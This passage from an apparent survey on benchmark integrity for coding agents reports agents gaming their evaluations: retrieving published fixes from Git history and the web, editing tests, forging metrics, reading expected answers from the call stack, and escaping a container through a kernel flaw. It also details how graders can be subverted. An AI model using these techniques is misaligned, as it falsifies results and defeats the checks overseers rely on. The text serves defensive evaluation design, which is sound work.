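| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | under 1 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The leak also changed the order of the models. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for Multilingual, Composer ranked ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

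The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the audited successes, but removing the leaks lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14 points. If the audited runs are the ones behind its score of 87.1%, Opus 4.8 passed about 55 of every 100 tasks with a retrieved fix (0.63 × 87.1). It could apparently have solved about 40 of those 55 by itself, but looked up the answer anyway. The 14-point drop, rather than the 63%, estimates how much the leaks added to its score.

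That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Blocking the web also removes documentation and other material that an honest agent might use, which would make the fall too large. But the package registries stay open, and a registry may offer a newer release of the project the agent is repairing, which could make the fall too small. Jain calls this control a best effort. The post gives no error rate for the model that classified the runs, and the disagreements among Yang and colleagues' judges suggest that the rate could be considerable.

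Zheng and colleagues (2026) closed more routes to the answers in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark. Vaughan summarises their experiment in a blog post of the same name. The researchers tested seven models, first with the original setup and then with four controls: a fresh repository with one commit, concealed answer files, filtered task information with anonymous identifiers, and a block on code-hosting sites. A third condition added corrections to 102 faulty tasks.

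| Condition | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 78.80% | 49.98% |
| With the four controls | 57.32% | 49.11% |
| With controls and corrected tasks | 59.51% | 49.93% |

In the original setup, GLM-5.2 opened local answer files on 103 tasks and obtained answers from the network on 49. With the controls in place, it opened no answer files, and risky network operations fell by 99.3%. Vaughan also reports that 186 of GLM-5.2's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a net loss of 171 tasks out of 731, or 23.4 points. The table shows a fall of 21.48 points instead, so the counts may come from a different set of runs and are best treated as approximate. The difference between the two models is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

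Private code has the same problem if agents can access its history. Superconductor, a company that builds benchmarks from its customers' own pull requests, audited 339 attempts at ten tasks from its own codebase. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of these attempts. They reused it directly in 32 and relied on it while writing their own version in the other 17. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49, though it made only 30 attempts. After the company closed the leaks and repeated the contaminated runs, an agent running on Grok 4.5 dropped from first place to eighth.

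All 339 agents had run Git commands of some kind, mostly to list the history, so an audit that only counted such commands would have flagged all of them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines history mining by its purpose, as using the local repository's past to reconstruct a future fix instead of deriving it from the current code. To apply that definition, someone has to read what the agent found and what it did next.

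### What agents do when there is no answer to find

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave agents problems they had not seen, in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it. The agents first searched the Git history for the fix. Some then inspected Git's internal storage directly, and after that searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the source or for the hidden tests. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems. The models differed in whether they searched at all, how often, and how far they went.

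Superconductor saw much less of this. After it cut off the later history, only two agents tried to fetch more. Its tasks were ordinary features from a web application, and many agents could presumably finish them without help. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, as Gui's results suggest, hard benchmarks will prompt more attempts than easy ones, even with the same models.

Gui argues that agents learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. There is good evidence that such environments existed and rewarded the behaviour. Runs in *Avalon-M1* earned full marks with material from the network, and the *Maco-RL* developers saw agents retrieve fixes during training as well as testing. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, was trained on SWE-bench images that still contained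 the later commits. The developers counted commands associated with searching the history and found that the model tended to earn its rewards by looking at those commits. Vaughan adds that the developer of GLM-5.2, whose score fell 21 points without the leaks, had acknowledged that the model learned to read protected files during reinforcement learning.

None of this shows that leaky training caused the searches Gui observed. Human developers also search a project's history, and a model could have learned the practice from their work. Instructions also matter, since Jain found that attempts increased when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may reflect more of this training, a better ability to find things, or both.

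A direct test would train two copies of one model, one in leaky environments and one in clean ones, and then put both in an environment like Gui's. The MiMo developers came closest to this when they cleaned their training images, and they report that their model then showed no reward hacking. But the leaky experiment used a different model, and a model trained and tested without later commits has little chance to show a habit of searching for answers. Leaky training can clearly reward that habit, but how much of current models' behaviour it explains is still unknown.

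Developers have reason to remove answers from the training environment, because a model that earns rewards by copying them is not learning to repair code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes removing later commits and leftover files from the images used for training.

### A cleaning procedure and what each step costs

The steps below go from the repository outwards. The network comes last because the earlier steps may need it to download packages.

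1. **History.** The simplest method is to delete the Git history and save the starting code as a single new commit, as Cursor does. The cost is that the agent can no longer look up when a line changed or why, which developers often do when something that used to work has broken. Superconductor keeps the commits before the starting point and removes everything later, including labels, links to other copies and stored commits that no label reaches. Epoch AI, a research organisation, removes the history after the date of the original issue. These methods keep the task more realistic, but a single forgotten label can bring the fix back, as happened with SWE-bench.
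2. **Files.** The designer removes build folders, caches, duplicate source directories, task configuration files and any passwords or access tokens. It's safer to copy the files the agent needs into a clean container than to hunt for the ones it should not have. The agent may then have to build the project again, which takes time, and some projects won't run until it does.
3. **Packages.** The designer installs the libraries that the project needed at the time of the bug, and checks that no later release of the project itself is present. This costs little realism, since developers often work with fixed versions, but old libraries can be hard to install. The agent also loses the option of upgrading a library to solve a problem.
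4. **Network.** The harness blocks all connections and then permits only those on an *allowlist*, a list of the addresses that the agent's machine may contact. Every site left off the list is a source of help that a working developer would have.

The hardest choice is how to restrict network access. Superconductor blocked GitHub and left the rest of the web open. This lets agents read documentation, but the designer has to think of every site that might hold a copy of the answer, and Cursor's agent found one on a mirror page. An allowlist is safer because it blocks any site the designer didn't think of.

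An allowlist can still expose answers if a site on it hosts them. ProgramBench's agents obtained source code through package managers, and Cursor's list permits the registries that package managers use. A designer can prevent this by installing every library in advance and blocking all connections, as Epoch AI does. If the agent needs to install libraries itself, the designer can provide a private copy of the registry that contains only releases from before the fix.

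Working offline also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that turns public projects into offline coding tasks. The system excludes projects that need outside services or network access, and keeps a project only if all its tests pass in a fresh container without a connection. Software that communicates over a network can stay if its tests use simulated replies or connections within the machine. A benchmark built this way will contain fewer programs that depend on live services, so its scores are weaker evidence of how well a model handles that kind of work.

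Closing only some of the routes achieves little. According to the study of vulnerability patching, history and web search lead to the same fix, so an agent that finds one closed can try the other. Jain also notes that some evaluations are meant to measure how well agents use the history and the web. Those can leave both open, as long as the task has no published fix or the score isn't presented as a measure of unaided repair.

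### Removing the source altogether

ProgramBench avoids much of this cleaning by giving the agent no source code. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation, and must write new code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. It can run the program with any input and see what it does, so it can work out the required behaviour without seeing the tests. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

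Giving the agent the finished program creates a new risk, because the program is itself a correct answer. Yang and colleagues set its file permissions so that the agent can run it but not read it, which prevents the agent from converting it back into source code. An agent might also submit the original program inside a thin wrapper, so the harness deletes every file identical to the original before grading. The repository contains one anonymous commit, so its history doesn't reveal where the project came from. The container has no internet connection.

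The tests check only the program's external behavior, and the median task has 770 tests. Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none passed every test on any task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. This result shows that strong coding models had no easy way around the task, though newer models have since appeared.

However, ProgramBench measures a different skill from SWE-bench and can't replace it as a test of how well agents change existing code. Most professional programming is work of that kind, and an agent that can rebuild a small tool from its behaviour may still be poor at finding a fault in somebody else's large project.

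Removing answers from the environment also doesn't remove what the model has memorised, which may include the public source code of programs such as SQLite. Yang and colleagues tried to make memorised code less useful by requiring models to write in a different programming language from the original. The two Claude Opus models scored lower under this rule, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other models barely changed. The rule changes how hard the task is as well as how useful remembered code is, so we can't tell from these results how much the models had relied on memory.

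## Keeping tests and grader code where the agent cannot reach them

After removing the fix from the working environment, a designer still has to decide where to put the hidden tests and the grader. Existing benchmarks have put them in places ranging from the agent's own folder to a separate container. Several common placements stop the agent from reading or changing the tests while it works, but a good one also keeps anything the agent did to its machine from affecting the grading afterwards.

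### Tests in the agent's own folder

The weakest arrangement is to leave the tests in the agent's working folder and instruct the agent not to look at them. The agent's tools can still open any file there. Even an agent that follows the instruction may see a test by accident, because a search for a function's name also prints the matching lines of the test file.

In ImpossibleBench's default setup, some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. A clear instruction makes it easier to call such an edit a violation afterwards, but it doesn't keep the edit from affecting the score.

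### Copying the tests in after the agent stops

Terminal-Bench's harness copies the tests into the agent's container only after the agent has finished. The rules in Terminal-Bench's *Task overview* require designers to put test scripts in a separate folder, not in the image from which the container starts. Bercovich (2026) explains in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that this is because the agent can generally open anything built into the image.

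Late copying is cheap, and it keeps the tests secret while the agent works. It doesn't protect the grading, which takes place on a machine that the agent has been free to change. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs on Harbor, a framework for agent tasks. In the format that Harbor's *Task Structure* describes, a typical task goes through these steps:

1. The harness copies the tests into the agent's container.
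2. A shell in the container starts the test script.
3. The script fetches a test tool and its libraries.
4. The test tool runs the hidden tests against the agent's work.
5. The script writes 1 or 0 to a reward file, depending on whether the test tool reported success.
6. The harness reads the reward file.

Steps 2 to 5 all depend on programs that the agent could have replaced, such as the shell, the download tool and Python. The Terminal-Bench attack with a replaced download tool took effect at step 3, so the agent didn't need to see or alter the hidden tests.

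Terminal-Bench's rules add to this dependence by directing designers to install the test tools from the test script. This keeps those tools out of the image, but the script then has to download software through the machine that the agent has altered. A program that the agent left running in the background could also wait for the tests to arrive, then read them or overwrite the reward file.

Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks that found ways to cheat on more than 15% of tasks. The methods included altering a programming language's standard library and replacing installed programs. Copying the tests in after the agent finishes prevents neither. Checking the tools before use is a weak fix, because the checking program sits in the same container. The fix is to run the tests in a container the agent has never used, which separates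 the grader's tools from the agent's machine.

### Restoring test files before grading

A designer can't hide a project's existing tests if the agent is supposed to run them. The agent can edit those files, so the grader has to restore the originals before it runs anything. ImpossibleBench did this in its read-only condition. SWE-bench applies its hidden tests after the agent's patch for a similar reason.

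Restoring the files also matters when nobody is cheating. Houlamy and colleagues graded the same work twice, once with the original graders of Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE and once with their own system, SplitBench, which always uses the benchmark's test files. The results differed in 18 of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of these, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader ran those files. A test that doesn't compile can stop other tests from running, so an honest agent may lose marks.

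Restoring works only for files that have an original. A patch can add a new settings file that the test tool loads automatically, and on SWE-bench such a file can change the reported result of every test. The grader can prevent this by taking all automatically loaded files from the original repository and discarding any that the agent added. This rule doesn't work for tasks that ask the agent to change the test settings.

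Bercovich applies the same idea to the rest of the program. If the task is to add a feature to a larger application, the grader should test the feature with a clean copy of the original code, so that unrelated changes by the agent can't produce a pass.

### Giving the grader's files to another system user

On Linux, file permissions can stop the agent from opening the grader's files if those files belong to the administrator account, called root, and the agent runs as an ordinary user. The files can then stay in the agent's container throughout the run. According to Houlamy and colleagues, METR's Task Standard, a format for packaging agent tasks, separates its scoring code from the agent in this way. Harbor lets a designer name separate users for the agent and the grader, but both settings are optional.

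File permissions don't protect the answers if the agent runs as root or the designer forgets to restrict a file. They can also fail during grading. When a grader running as root starts a program the agent wrote, that program also runs as root and can read the protected answers. The grader therefore has to switch to an ordinary user before it runs any submitted code.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed the Rewardkit Worker, a tool that runs submitted code as an ordinary user inside the grading container. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the expected answers stay in that container, protected only by file permissions, and that each task's author decides whether to use the Worker.

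An agent without root access can also do less of its legitimate work. Bercovich agrees that root makes cheating easier but would still give agents unrestricted access, since otherwise they spend time struggling with permissions and the task becomes hard in an uninteresting way. That is reasonable for a system administration benchmark, but it means that user separation can't be the main defence there and the designer needs a boundary outside the container.

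### Separate packages and private directories

Designers often split a benchmark's source code into separate packages for the tasks and the grader, or keep the answers in a private directory. Harbor has one folder that defines the agent's environment and others for the tests and the reference solution. MLE-bench, which OpenAI built in 2024 from past Kaggle contests, prepares a public folder of data for each contest and a private one with the answers.

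The division protects the tests only if the designer also keeps the private part out of the agent's container. The operating system doesn't enforce the boundary between packages, so if the designer installs both in one image, the grader is just ordinary files on the agent's disk, even if its folder is named "private". A designer can check for this by starting the finished container with the agent's own permissions and searching it for the grader's files.

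Loading the two packages into one process (a running program with its own memory) gives even less protection. In Python, a submitted function can inspect the functions that called it, read their variables and replace code that the process will use later. This is how the model in METR's example took the scorer's answer from the chain of running calls.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that corrected SWE-Bench Pro) reports another case, in which the agent had to write a program that marks answers to mathematics problems. The program searched the call stack for the verdict the test expected and returned it. Moving the test to another package would not have helped, because the expected verdict was in memory while the test ran. The fix is to run the submission in a separate process under its own restricted user, and to exchange only inputs and outputs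 with it.

The answers also need to stay out of the grader's code if anyone might see that code. In SplitBench's version of a chess task, a comment in the grader gave the expected answer. An attacking agent with access to the code, but not to the answer file, read the comment and passed.

### A scorer on the host

The scorer can run as an ordinary program on the host, the machine that runs the containers. An agent inside a container then has no direct way to open or edit it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, works this way.

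Host-side scoring is strongest when the submission is only data. In the same chess task, the agent has to find the winning moves in a picture of a board and write them to a file. SplitBench reads the file up to a fixed size and compares the moves with the answers on the host, without running any of the agent's code. This method also suits MLE-bench, because its agents submit tables of predictions.

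A scorer is harder to protect when it has to run the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues report that Inspect scorers typically do this in the agent's own sandbox, so the tests run among the tools, files and processes that the agent left there. The agent can't touch the scorer's code, but it controls the machine where the tests run. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes a way to combine the two designs, using a bridge that turns a Harbor test script into an Inspect scorer, which runs the script to produce the reward. Readers of a benchmark therefore need to know where the tests ran, as well as whether the scorer was on the host.

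Anything the scorer reads can give the agent a way to attack the host. Some file formats carry code that runs when a program opens the file, and Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders opening agents' files in such formats. On the host, this would give the agent's code access to the scorer and its answers. Plain data can also do damage. In one early SplitBench task, a reviewer noticed that the scorer reserved memory based on a number in the submission, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. SplitBench now limits the scorer's memory and accepts only data that fits a declared format and size.

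### A separate grading container

Grading in a second container, started from a clean image after the agent has finished, leaves behind most of the changes the agent made to its machine. SWE-bench grades patches this way. Harbor (2026) added a similar mode in May, in which the designer lists the files the grader needs and Harbor copies only those into the grading container. Altered download tools and background programs are not carried over. The designer can install the test tools in the grading image beforehand, which also avoids failed downloads during grading.

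The separate mode was opt-in when Harbor introduced it, but Harbor's current documentation (*Environment variables*) lists it as the default. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 both run on Harbor, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 still grades in the agent's container, while DeepSWE v1.1 uses a separate one. A score reported as "run on Harbor" could come from either arrangement. Designers who depend on the separate mode should set it explicitly, since the default has changed once already.

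The agent and the grader can share settings even when they don't share files. These settings include environment variables, which are named values, sometimes passwords, that programs receive from the system. If a designer asks for a separate grader without defining its environment, Harbor copies the agent's environment, including these variables, into the grading container. A password that only the grader needs should go in the grader's own settings, because the agent also receives anything in the shared settings.

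Copying selected files also loses part of the agent's work, such as a server it left running or a program it installed outside the copied folders. When Houlamy and colleagues moved Terminal-Bench 2.0 to SplitBench, 21 of its 89 tasks did not convert. Five of these needed special privileges or system folders, three needed a running process, and two left their results outside any folder SplitBench could copy. Strict copying rules can also reject good work. SplitBench refused seven attempts because they contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.

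Harbor's *Results and artifacts* describes a partial safeguard for tasks that use a database or another service in a helper container. The designer can save the service's state to a file, such as a copy of the database. Harbor stops the agent's container before it collects the file, so leftover processes can't interfere. But if Harbor fails to collect an ordinary output file, it only records the problem and lets the run continue. The grader has to count a missing file as a failure, or an agent could gain by deleting one.

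The submission still enters the grading container, where it can compromise the grading. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The agent's file switched off part of the checking and then gave an invalid proof. The separate grader accepted the file as a legitimate submission, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded full marks. The agent had never touched the grader's container, but the designer had allowed the submission to change how the grader checked it. The designer can prevent this by setting the checker's options on the grader's side, where the submission cannot change them.

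Submitted code also runs next to the tests. Harbor's *Overview* requires the test script to write its reward inside the environment, where the submission may also be able to write. Tests that share a container can interfere with each other. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The tests run the Python side first, so it can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this by starting a fresh container for each test or group of tests. It also compares the results outside the container that runs the submission, a design called split verification.

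All of this assumes that the agent cannot escape its container. Containers on one machine share the host's operating-system kernel, and in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw to leave a container and gain root access to the host. Virtual machines provide a stronger boundary. But Houlamy and colleagues argue that stronger isolation alone would not have stopped the known attacks on graders, because those attacks use access that the benchmark grants, such as permission to change the test runner.

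### How programming contests handle untrusted code

Automatic graders for programming contests faced these problems long before coding agents existed. Mareš's *Security of Grading Systems* (2021) surveys attacks on these graders. According to Houlamy and colleagues, some submissions fill the grader's disk, and others produce huge outputs when compiled, so the harm starts before the program runs. Mareš recommends keeping the trusted parts of the grader apart from the submissions, running submitted code in a sandbox, and connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface.

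Mareš's advice fits a benchmark such as HumanEval, where the submission is a single function. In a contest, the entrant sends one program and the organisers supply the compiler, the test tools and the machine. But in a terminal task graded in the agent's container, the agent supplies altered versions of all three. To follow the advice there, a designer first has to reduce the agent's work to something like a contest entry. SplitBench does this by comparing the agent's files with the original image and copying only the changes in certain folders, up to a fixed number of files and bytes.

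### The frameworks compared

The next table follows the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues, and the details of the two Harbor modes come from Harbor's documentation. The table includes SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, which grades work on the same machine the agent used.

| Framework | Where submitted code runs during grading | What separates the agent from the grader |
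|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Nothing that prevents tampering with the tests |
| Harbor, shared mode (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | The agent's container | Late copying, and different users if the designer sets them |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Different system users |
| Inspect | Usually the agent's sandbox | The scorer runs on the host |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | Only a patch crosses, but the verdict depends on the test log |
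| Harbor, separate mode (DeepSWE v1.1) | A separate grading container | Only the listed files cross |

Houlamy and colleagues conclude that none of these frameworks rules out a false success report by design. They are comparing the frameworks with their own system, but the conclusion follows from the middle column, which shows that every framework runs the submitted code in the same place as the tests, where the code could change the test results.

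### How much cheating each measure would have stopped

BenchShield is a tool that checks whether a benchmark score could have come from cheating. It inspects a task's files before a run, then records what passes between the agent and the grader. To test it, Zheng and colleagues took 456 runs from a pool of more than 31,000 on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, and had three people review each one. Of these runs, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes. The researchers deliberately provoked some of the exploits, so 69% is not a normal cheating rate.

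The tool sorts each weakness into one of seven "integrity dimensions". The researchers then worked out which recorded exploits a separate grading environment would have prevented. A task counts as fixed on a dimension only if the separate environment blocks every recorded exploit that used a weakness in that dimension.

| Dimension | Requirement | Effect of a separate grading environment |
|---|---|---|
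| Observation | The agent cannot see protected files | Fixes 82–95% of exposed tasks |
| Authority | The agent cannot change the grader's files or tools | Same range |
| Handoff | Only the declared submission reaches the grader | Same range |
| Reward source | The score comes from the trusted grader | Same range |
| Failure handling | A crash or missing result never counts as a pass | None |
| Release and reset | Logs and leftovers do not leak between runs | Some, but the paper's text gives no figure |
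| Meaning | A pass shows that the agent did the intended task | None |

A separate environment thus improves five of the seven dimensions, four of them greatly. The other two depend on how the grader interprets a result. A grader that counts a crash as a pass will do so in any container. The Lean exploit and a weak test both fall under the last dimension, where a pass doesn't mean what the designer intended.

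Simpler measures achieve part of the same effect. Hiding the grader's files until grading begins, as late copying does, gives most of the improvement on observation, so most of those leaks were files left in the agent's environment. Running the agent as an ordinary user fixes about half of the exposed tasks on observation and about half on authority. Making task files read-only fixes a third on authority, but the agent could still alter the software around those files or put something harmful in its submission.

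Blocking the network fixed only 2% of exposed tasks in this collection because most of the exploits were local. On SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from public pull requests, scores fell sharply once agents lost access to published fixes. A designer who builds tasks from old bugs therefore shouldn't take the 2% as a reason to leave the network open.

The figures for separate environments are probably too high as forecasts, because Zheng and colleagues traced old exploits without rerunning the agents, and agents often look for another route when one closes. In a 2026 experiment summarised by Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues put the grader in a separate container with a clean image and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. That attacker was trying to cheat and knew how the grader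 worked, so 63% is close to a worst case. Still, the result shows that a clean container gives limited protection if the submitted code can influence the verdict.

Using only task files, BenchShield found 77–100% of the known chains of weaknesses, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an automated auditor, found 23–94%. When BenchShield was used to classify 144 runs, it left 18 undecided and classified 96% of the rest correctly. It wrongly flagged three honest runs. A model that saw only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time, which is a good reason to record what reaches the grader as well as what the agent did.

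### Placements and exposures

The table treats each placement separately, but a designer can combine them, and the right combination depends on what the agent submits. A host-side scorer is enough for a file of plain answers. Submitted code needs a separate container with its own tools. If the task ends in a running server, the designer may have to keep the agent's container for grading and accept a weaker boundary.

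| Placement | Can the agent read the tests while it works? | Can it change the tests or grader? | Can altered tools or leftover programs affect grading? | Can submitted code interfere as the tests run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same folder, with an instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests copied in late | No | Yes, through a program left running | Yes | Yes |
| Test files restored | Yes, if they were already in the repository | Edits do not last, but added files may | Yes, if grading stays in the agent's container | Yes |
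| Files owned by another user | No, if the agent is not root and the permissions are right | No, on the same conditions | Yes, if the grader uses anything the agent can change | Yes, and with the grader's rights unless it switches user |
| Private package or directory outside the image | No, until the harness copies it in | No, until then | Depends on where the grader runs | Depends on where the grader runs |
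| Scorer on the host | No | No, unless a harmful file takes over the scorer | Yes, if the scorer runs code in the agent's sandbox | Yes, if it runs submitted code; no, if it only reads plain data |
| Separate grading container | No | Not before grading starts | No, unless the submission carries them in | Yes |

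## Judging results when the submitted code cannot be trusted

A grader usually has to run submitted code to find out whether it works. The agent has stopped by then, but its code often runs in the same environment as the tests, their expected values and the program that records which tests passed. Even if the tests were secret until then, the score can be false, because the code can read an expected value during the test or falsely report success.

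A *forged result* is a report of success that the submitted code produces and the grader accepts without an independent check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a simple one. An agent had to train a machine-learning model and report three measures of how well it predicted. The agent, running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the model and only checked for three numbers in the report and a model file on disk. The agent made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file as the model, and passed. The forgery failed only when the benchmark recalculated the numbers on data the agent had never seen.

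### How submitted code can change a test result

A test runner finds the tests, runs them and lists the outcomes. In Python and many other languages, it often loads the tests and the submitted code into one process, so the submission can interfere at any point between the function call and the final list. It can return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, as some agents did in ImpossibleBench, according to Houlamy and colleagues. It can add code that runs after each test and changes a recorded failure to a pass. It can also end the process early with a success exit status.

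Restoring the original test files doesn't prevent any of this. Even if the files are exactly as the designer wrote them and each test correctly detects the fault, the submission can still change the outcome afterwards in memory. A grader can discard settings files that the agent added, but it has to run the submission's source code in order to test it.

Checking one report against another helps only if the submission can't influence both. SWE-bench compares the log with the exit status, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that this catches fake passing lines in the log only when the test command also ends with an error. The exit status isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the container where the submitted code runs. Houlamy and colleagues tried 429 tampering attacks on the original graders of two benchmarks, and 230 succeeded.

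In all these cases, nothing separates the code that produces a value from the code that checks it. The fix is to take the value out of the container and compare it with the expected value somewhere the submitted code cannot reach.

### Split verification, step by step

SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, uses split verification to keep the comparison out of the submission's reach. The design assumes that the submission may take complete control of the container that runs it. A task that requires running code goes through these steps:

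1. **Capture the changed files.** After the agent's container stops, SplitBench lists the changed files in the folders meant for the agent's work and records a digest of each, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The container used for this step has no network connection and runs nothing that the agent wrote.
2. **Replay them on a clean image.** SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original image. The agent's edits to test files stay behind, and so does anything it installed elsewhere or left running.
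3. **Send only the inputs.** The grader, which SplitBench calls the Oracle, sends the inputs for the current test into the container. It keeps the expected answers.
4. **Return only outputs.** A small program in the container, the adapter, runs the submission on those inputs and returns what came out. It doesn't judge the outputs. They must form a single value in JSON, a plain-text data format, with the fields and size that the task has declared.
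5. **Compare outside.** The grader checks the outputs against the expected answers in its own process on the host.

The submission can replace the adapter, so SplitBench doesn't let the adapter decide whether a test passes. A replaced adapter that returns "all tests passed" fails, because the grader compares its output with the expected values. To pass, the forged output must contain the right value for every input, and the submission first receives those inputs during grading. Because SplitBench starts the container itself, it can record which test each output belongs to, so the submission can't present one test's output as another's.

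A test fails if the adapter crashes, runs out of time or returns data in the wrong format. Only a fault in the surrounding system, such as a failure of the software that runs the containers, makes an attempt invalid. An invalid attempt never counts as a pass. SplitBench keeps the returned outputs, so the benchmark's operator can recalculate a verdict later without rerunning the agent's code.

### Where the value "ace" is before and after

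ABS is a scripting language whose interpreter is written in Go. In DeepSWE's stepped-slice task, the agent has to modify that interpreter so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns "ace". The original test is a single Go file that holds the input, the expected value and the comparison, and it runs together with the modified interpreter.

| Part of the test | Original grading | After conversion to SplitBench |
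|---|---|---|
| The input, `"abcdef"[::2]` | In the test file, next to the agent's code | The grader sends it into the container |
| The expected value, "ace" | In the same test file | In a data file outside the container |
| The call to the interpreter | Made by the test | Made by the adapter |
| The comparison with "ace" | In the process that runs the agent's code | In the grader's process on the host |
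| What leaves the container | A report of pass or fail | The type and text of the result |

Suppose the agent hasn't built the feature, and its interpreter returns the whole word "abcdef". Before conversion, the interpreter's code could search the test's memory for the expected answer, "ace", or change the recorded failure to a pass. After conversion, the container doesn't hold the expected answer, and the grader doesn't read any record of passes and failures. The submission has to compute the right letters from the input or already have them hard-coded.

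The expected result can also be an error. Another input, `"abcdef"[::0]`, should produce one because the step cannot be zero. The adapter returns the error message as text, and the grader compares that text in the same way.

The full conversion covers 12 tests with 109 inputs. The adapter has 57 lines of Python and 244 lines of Go, and the grader has another 259 lines of Python. That is 560 lines for one task, so converting a whole benchmark by hand would be a large project.

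### Random inputs and fresh containers

Some SplitBench tests generate random inputs from a *seed*, a number that fixes the whole sequence of random choices. An agent that knew the seed could calculate the inputs in advance and store an answer for each. The operator chooses a secret seed for each run, so even an agent that has read the grader's code can't predict the inputs.

The seed does not protect a test with fixed inputs, so protection depends mostly on keeping the answers out of the agent's reach. SplitBench's conversions keep the original cases and add no new ones, so the 109 ABS inputs are the same in every run. DeepSWE's tests are public, and an agent that remembers them can store a table of answers and pass.

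The designer of a new benchmark could use the seed to vary more of each test. For the slice task, the grader could draw a random eight-letter word and a step of 2, 3 or 4. That gives about 630 billion possible inputs (26⁸ × 3), too many for a table. The grader would then need a correct implementation to calculate the expected letters, and the designer would have to keep it outside the container too.

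A *case* is one test or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. SplitBench runs each case in a fresh container, which also stops a submission from saving the inputs from one case and using them in the next. The container has no network connection, and SplitBench destroys it when the case ends, so the submission can't pass the inputs on to anyone.

Each test case can start in a fresh container without repeating the slow compilation. SplitBench compiles the ABS interpreter once, saves the resulting container and gives each of the four cases its own copy. The compilation step receives no test inputs, so it can't carry information from one case to another.

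### What it took to convert two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues converted 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE v1.1, or 180 of 202 in total. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work. One agent rewrote a task's grading, and a second looked for ways to break the new grading. They repeated this until the second agent approved the result.

The second agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including a security problem in 67 tasks. Without its review, those problems would have gone into use. The median conversion took just under two hours of agent time and cost about $10 at public prices. The $10 excludes the agents that coordinated the project and the rework after rules changed, so the real cost was higher.

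Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as a running server or a speed measurement. Five exceeded limits on task size or computing resources. In two, the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests. Conversion of the last task stopped when a safety filter blocked the model doing it.

The converted graders also had to give ordinary work the same verdict as the originals. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each attempted every task twice under each system. The researchers then copied the files from each attempt and graded them with the other system. They left out five tasks whose tests check things that a copy of the files doesn't include, such as a running server. The remaining 175 tasks allowed 1,400 comparisons. Both systems returned a verdict in 1,374 of these, and the verdicts matched in 1,356, or 98.7%.

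Twelve of the 18 disagreements came from test files that the agent had changed or added. In five, all on one DeepSWE task, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed. The last involved a program whose parts ran in a varying order, so the same files could pass on one run and fail on the next. None came from a conversion mistake.

The missing comparisons could lower the agreement rate slightly. If the original graders would have passed all seven submissions that SplitBench rejected for containing symbolic links, agreement would be 98.2%. The other 19 comparisons are missing for reasons such as tests that hung under both systems and attempts that a model's safeguards refused.

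Agents also solved about the same number of tasks. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs under the original graders, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times under the original graders, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. GPT's drop to 134 could mean that SplitBench is somewhat harder, since it restricts network access and turns off web search. But Sonnet's two SplitBench runs also differed by seven tasks, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

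The agents in this comparison were trying to solve the tasks. High agreement on their work shows that the conversion kept the original standard, but it can't show how the grader would perform against an agent that tried to deceive it.

### Attacks by agents that know how the grader works

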